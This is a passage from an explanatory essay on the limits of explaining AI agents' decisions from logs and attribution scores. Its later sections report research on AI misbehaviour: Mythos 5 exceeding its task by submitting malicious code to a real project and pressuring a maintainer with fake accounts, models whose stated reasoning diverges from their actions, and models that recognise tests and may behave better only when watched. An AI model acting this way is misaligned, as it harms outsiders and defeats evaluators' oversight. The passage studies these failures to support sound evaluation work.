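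A log shows what happened before a failure but not what would have happened otherwise, and reading it better wouldn't solve that problem. Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example from ActBench, a collection of 24,000 runs in which attackers try to make agents do something unsafe. Of the successful attacks they could classify, 84.9% reached the agent through responses from online services, but 84.6% of the classified tasks delivered the attack that way. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for this route as for others, with a range of uncertainty from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data can't show whether the route affects an attack's success.

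*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026), a survey of such methods, ranks evidence about a step's contribution by strength. The weakest evidence is signs of progress in the log, followed by evidence that the agent used a piece of information. The strongest comes from rerunning the agent with something changed. The survey puts ContextCite in the middle because it shows that a sentence affected the agent's text, but not that the sentence changed the result of the task.

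Reading the log is still useful because it takes little compute and can suggest one or two causes worth testing, while rerunning every step of every failed run would take a lot. If GPT-5 blamed a wrongful refusal on a delivery date that the agent had dropped from its notes, the shop could restore the run at that point, put the date back and let the agent continue 100 times. It would also need 100 reruns without the date, since the agent might have granted some of those refunds anyway.

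## What features and decisions alone cannot reveal

Suppose the shop tries a second refund agent. It grants a request with probability 0.9 if the parcel was late, the customer is loyal, or both, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. For a loyal customer with a late parcel, the delay raises the probability by 0.8 if it is added before loyalty and by nothing if it is added after, so its Shapley value is 0.4. Loyalty also gets 0.4 and tone gets 0, the same values as for the first agent.

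Yet if this customer's parcel had come on time, the first agent's probability of granting the refund would fall from 0.9 to 0.3, while the second's would stay at 0.9. A shop that had only the scores couldn't tell which agent it was using.

An interaction term separates them. For two features, it is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects leave out:

interaction = v(late, loyal) − v(late) − v(loyal) + v(neither)

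For the first agent, the interaction term is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, because each fact makes the other count for more. For the second, it is 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0.1 = −0.8, because each fact makes the other redundant. The two scores, the interaction term and the starting probability of 0.1 together determine all four probabilities.

Measuring interactions takes more cases as the number of features grows. Ten features have 45 pairs, and measuring each pair's interaction around the actual case takes 56 cases, compared with 11 for leave-one-out. Ten scores, 45 interaction terms and a starting probability make 56 numbers, but ten features have 1,024 coalition values. Many different agents therefore share the same 56 numbers, for instance because three or more features can interact.

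Mohammadi's practice, which takes less computation, is to report a feature's effect when added alone, its effect when removed from the complete case, and its Shapley value. For the delay, these figures are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 with the first agent, and 0.8, 0 and 0.4 with the second. With more than two features, they can show that a feature interacts with others but not which ones.

### Scores no better than guessing

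The problem extends well beyond this pair of agents. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a family of methods including SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot, in general, show what a small change to a feature would do.

The theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output being explained and the model's average output over the reference cases. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions that each use one feature, each feature gets the score it would get in a model containing only its own function.

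The proof relies on two further assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its actual value, and the reference cases must include values outside the small range the user is asking about. Second, the set of possible models must include ones that do anything at all within that range and follow simple piecewise-linear rules elsewhere, a condition that neural networks of reasonable size satisfy. A yes-or-no feature does not vary continuously, although Bilodeau and his co-authors say the proof extends to features with more than a few distinct values.

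Suppose a user has a yes-or-no question about the model and must answer it from the feature's score alone. Sensitivity is the chance of answering yes when the true answer is yes, and specificity is the chance of answering no when the true answer is no. Both are worst-case figures, taken for whichever model is hardest to get right. The theorem is that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the model and tosses a coin gets a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5, and one who always answers yes gets a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Both reach the limit, and no way of interpreting the score can beat it. In this sense, the scores are no better than guessing. This doesn't mean they mislead people about half of all real models.

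A small example contains most of the proof. Three agents decide on refunds using only the number of days a parcel was late. The customer's parcel was four days late, and the reference case is a parcel that came on time. The question is whether a slightly longer delay would have raised the chance of a refund.

| Agent | Refund probability, on time | Refund probability, four days late | Effect of a slightly longer delay | Score of the delay |
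|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.5 | Raises it | 0.4 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | Lowers it | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | Raises it | 0 |

With one feature, the score must equal the difference between the two probabilities, by completeness. A user who sees a score of 0.4 and answers "raises it" with probability *p* is right about agent A with probability *p* and about agent B with probability 1 − *p*. These probabilities add up to 1, the limit in the theorem. Agents A and C show the reverse problem: they behave alike around four days but have different scores.

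The general proof does the same for any score and any behaviour near the actual case. It keeps that behaviour fixed and adjusts the model's output elsewhere until the average over the reference cases produces the desired score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because the proof can use a model in which the other features have no effect. The full theorem assumes that outputs can take any value, so it fits log-odds better than probabilities, but the table shows that the same problem can occur with probabilities.

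To test networks that were not built to defeat explanations, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They used each attribution method to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

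Those tests mostly changed a feature by up to 10% of its range, which suits local methods. On the images, each feature was a single pixel, and few people need to know how making one pixel slightly brighter would affect the output. The results are more worrying for tables, where people often want to know the effect of changing one feature. The paper cites a study of eligibility rules for cancer trials, which interpreted a Shapley value near zero as meaning that a rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival.

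The theorem doesn't count against Shapley values as a way to divide a gap. Someone who wants to know what would happen if a feature changed should ask that directly, which is also what Bilodeau and his co-authors recommend. To find out whether a feature affects the output at all within a range of width δ, they try *n* random values. If the output can change by at most L per unit of the feature, a change of at least ε comes to light with probability

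1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and the test never raises a false alarm. With L = 1, five queries are enough to detect a 1% change in output over a 5% range more than 90% of the time. If ten features may change together, it takes about 20,000. These figures assume that each query returns the exact output. An analyst who sees only actions would need far more runs to notice a change of one percentage point.

More queries therefore solve this problem if the analyst chooses them to answer the specific question. One query is enough to tell the two refund agents apart, because with the parcel on time the probability is 0.3 for one and 0.9 for the other. Access to an agent's internals is only a limited help. A plain gradient reliably answers questions about sufficiently small changes, but Integrated Gradients is still subject to the theorem even though it also uses gradients.

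### Features nobody listed

Direct queries can test only the features the analyst has thought of. Suppose another refund agent ignores loyalty and relies on whether the customer attached a photograph, which is missing from the shop's list. It grants 80% of requests with a photograph and 20% of those without. Loyal customers know the procedure, so 80% of them attach one, compared with 30% of new customers.

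In the log, this agent grants 68% of requests from loyal customers and 38% of those from new ones. An analyst working from the log would estimate loyalty's effect as 0.30, although the agent never considers it. As under the conditional rule, a feature the agent ignores gets credit because it is correlated with one the agent uses. If the analyst instead reran old requests and switched only the customer's status, loyalty would correctly get zero. The photograph would stay the same in both versions and get no score at all.

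The scores don't show whether the agent also uses unlisted features. They add up to the difference between the agent's output with all the listed features and its output with none, however many unlisted ones it uses.

Repeated runs can at least reveal that the feature list is incomplete. The shop could take several requests that match on every listed feature and run each one 50 times. If the list were complete, the agent would grant them all at about the same rate. With this agent, some would come out near 80% and others near 20%, with a standard error of about six points. The log has only one decision per request, so a 68% grant rate among loyal customers could equally come from an agent that gives each of them a 68% chance.

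After that, the shop needs a better list of features rather than more runs. It might think of the photograph by reading requests with high and low grant rates side by side, or by using activation-based methods if it had internal access. It would then have to add and remove photographs to confirm that they affect the agent's decisions.

### The same decisions for different reasons

With a complete list of the input features and unlimited queries, an analyst could determine the agent's probabilities for every combination of features, but not how the agent arrives at them. One agent might apply the returns policy, while another favours whatever has earned high customer ratings in the past. If the two rules agree on every kind of request the analyst can try, every black-box method gives both agents the same scores.

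A real example comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) gave eight language models 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. They recorded whether each model tried to attack anyone outside the challenge, such as the maintainers of open-source software. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both had a 0% rate of delivering malicious code to an outsider.

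The researchers could also read the models' written reasoning. When the models held back, Opus 5.5 mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, while GPT-5.5 mainly reasoned that it would run into practical obstacles. Such obstacles can disappear, and the researchers suggest that models like GPT-5.5 might attack more often where attacking is easier.

A more detailed record of decisions would have helped a little here, since GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested attacks without delivering them, while Opus 5.5 did not. The reasoning is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers cannot verify that it reflects what drives the decision.

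Some questions about an agent's reasons can't be answered from its behaviour, however detailed the record. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study agents that have a world model, an internal account of what causes what, and choose the action it predicts will work best. They ask whether such an agent's decision is fair according to its own model, meaning that the model predicts the same result if the person had belonged to a different group. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with a predicted difference of zero and also with large differences, because the possible values always span a full point on a scale from −1 to 1. A shop can still measure whether its agent treats two groups of customers differently, but it can't learn from those measurements what the agent's model implies about fairness.

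Internal access doesn't always resolve the ambiguity. When an agent that plans with a world model does badly, either its forecasts were wrong or it used good forecasts badly. In *Dual-Frontier*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) define the decision rule's share of the loss as the part that would remain if the agent had a perfect world model, and attribute the rest to faulty forecasts. They construct a family of environments in which the agent's runs look identical, however many there are, but the decision rule's share ranges from none of the loss to all of it.

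Suppose an agent loses the shop €10 per request compared with the best possible choices. In the worst case, any estimate of how much of that loss comes from the decision rule would be off by at least €5 on average, which is no better than always answering €5. This holds even if the analyst knows both the decision rule and the world model exactly. The analyst still doesn't know what would have happened after actions the agent never took, and can only find out by having some of them tried. For example, the shop might offer some customers a replacement instead of a refund and see how many come back.

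### New situations

Two agents that behave identically today may behave differently when circumstances change. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Its patients fall into five equally common types that nobody can tell apart. Blood pressure has two levels, and only two of the five types are ever at level 1. The AI has learned exactly how often each treatment works in this population. It then has to treat patients who also take a second drug, which sets their blood pressure to level 1.

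The past data show how two types of patient respond at that level, but not how the other three would. The AI's world model has to fill the gap, and two models that fit the data perfectly can fill it in opposite ways:

| | Success rate of treatment 0 | Success rate of treatment 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One world model | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| Another world model | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

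Without any data, the advantage the AI assigns to treatment 1 could be anywhere from −1 to 1. Data on its behaviour narrow this to between −0.4 and 0.8, but the range still includes zero, so an observer can't rule out either treatment.

In this simple case, the lower end of the range is

P₁(level 1, success) + P₀(level 1, failure) − 1

where P₁ and P₀ are the probabilities observed under treatments 1 and 0. Here that is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. If the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, neither probability can exceed the share of past patients at level 1. The formula can therefore rule out treatment 0 only if more than half of the past patients were already in the condition that the new setting imposes on everyone. That is a demanding requirement. A year in which one parcel in a hundred was late would be a poor guide to how an agent would act once it knew that a strike had delayed every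 parcel.

Bellot and his co-authors find that prediction is easier when the agent correctly understands the effects of its actions in the setting where the data comes from, and the observer knows what will change. Data from several settings narrows the range, as does knowing which variables influence which others. If the observer doesn't know exactly what will change, information about the new cases can still help. For example, knowing that 90% of patients in a new population are at level 1, instead of 40%, limits the advantage of treatment 1 to between −0.55 and 1.

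If the agent and the observer know only that some variable will behave differently, but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision, whatever the past data contain. Hidden goals also widen the range. The medical AI might have learned to pursue its own notion of health instead of the measured one. If the two notions agree in at least 90% of the cases where the measured one indicates health, the range widens from [−0.4, 0.8] to [−0.64, 0.82]. If the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the range is again [−1, 1].

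These results apply to agents that work out the consequences of a change. If an agent's parameters are fixed and it receives exactly the same input as before, including its memory, its action probabilities are the same whether or not there is a strike. The uncertainty arises when the new setting produces inputs the analyst has never tried, or when someone tells the agent about the change.

Extra features would help if they recorded what differs between the settings, and access to the agent's internals would help if it revealed the agent's world model. But if an analyst can run the agent, the simplest solution is to simulate the new situation and see what the agent does. That works only if the agent behaves in the simulation as it would in reality.

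### When the agent suspects a test

Many current models can recognise a test, at least sometimes, and an attribution query is a kind of test. The most detailed evidence comes from a July 2026 incident in which UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had internet access, and its usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

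During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it was targeting as "personas" in the exercise. In their October 2026 replay study, Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether it would have stopped with better information. They returned to the moment just before it submitted the code. In long tasks, software periodically condenses an agent's history into a summary, and they edited that summary. They replaced misleading words such as "persona" with neutral ones, then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator producing the results of its actions. Separately, they asked it direct questions about the same situation.

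Each model was run 25 times at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. But with about four, it began to state in its answers, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

The clarifications had a large effect on the model's answer but no detectable effect on its action. It attacked in all 25 runs, although the true rate could still be as low as about 89%. An analyst who used the model's answers as a substitute for its decisions would have concluded that the clarifications worked. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs, so its actions did respond to some text.

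Six of the seven models the researchers compared showed the same mismatch: they often attacked in situations where they stated that attacking would harm a real person. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

Mythos 5 also cited a feature that few analysts would have listed, an instruction file for AI coding assistants. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, the model gave this file as evidence that the maintainer was part of the exercise. Many human developers keep such a file. The researchers did not add or remove the file, so its effect on the attack is unknown.

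The researchers used the 100 simulated challenges to study whether Mythos 5 suspected it was being tested. Mythos 5 delivered malicious code in 60% of runs. Its reasoning raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it would behave as intended, in only 2% of runs. When the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified an alignment test as at least part of the purpose. The question may have prompted some of those answers, but the gap shows that a model can fail to mention a test it can recognise.

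The newer Anthropic models attacked much less often. Opus 5 delivered malicious code in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. They also suspected an alignment test much more often, so they may behave better in general or only when they suspect a test. The researchers accept that they can't confidently tell which. More runs of the same challenges would measure the attack rates more precisely but wouldn't separate the two explanations.

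Suspicion can also distort results in the opposite direction, since an agent that believes nothing is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fake, so the researchers left it out of their main replay results. But such statements are not a reliable sign that an agent would act differently in a real situation. Mythos 5 had treated real people as simulated, and the study cites an OpenAI finding that models described their situation as simulated in 0.76% of the company's real internal traffic.

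Measuring suspicion in this investigation required access to the models' reasoning and could not have been done from features and decisions alone. The reasoning is still imperfect evidence because it comes from the model under study. A developer can also build a system to mislead explanations based on queries, in which case even many consistent results would prove little.

For ordinary agents, realistic queries are the best precaution. A refund request copied from the log with one detail changed is harder to recognize as a test than an invented scenario with unusually high stakes. The shop can also replay a sample of recent requests unchanged and compare the share the agent grants with the share it granted when the requests were live. If the two differ by more than chance, either the replay failed to reproduce the original conditions or the agent behaves differently under test. In both cases,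 the shop shouldn't trust scores based on those replays.
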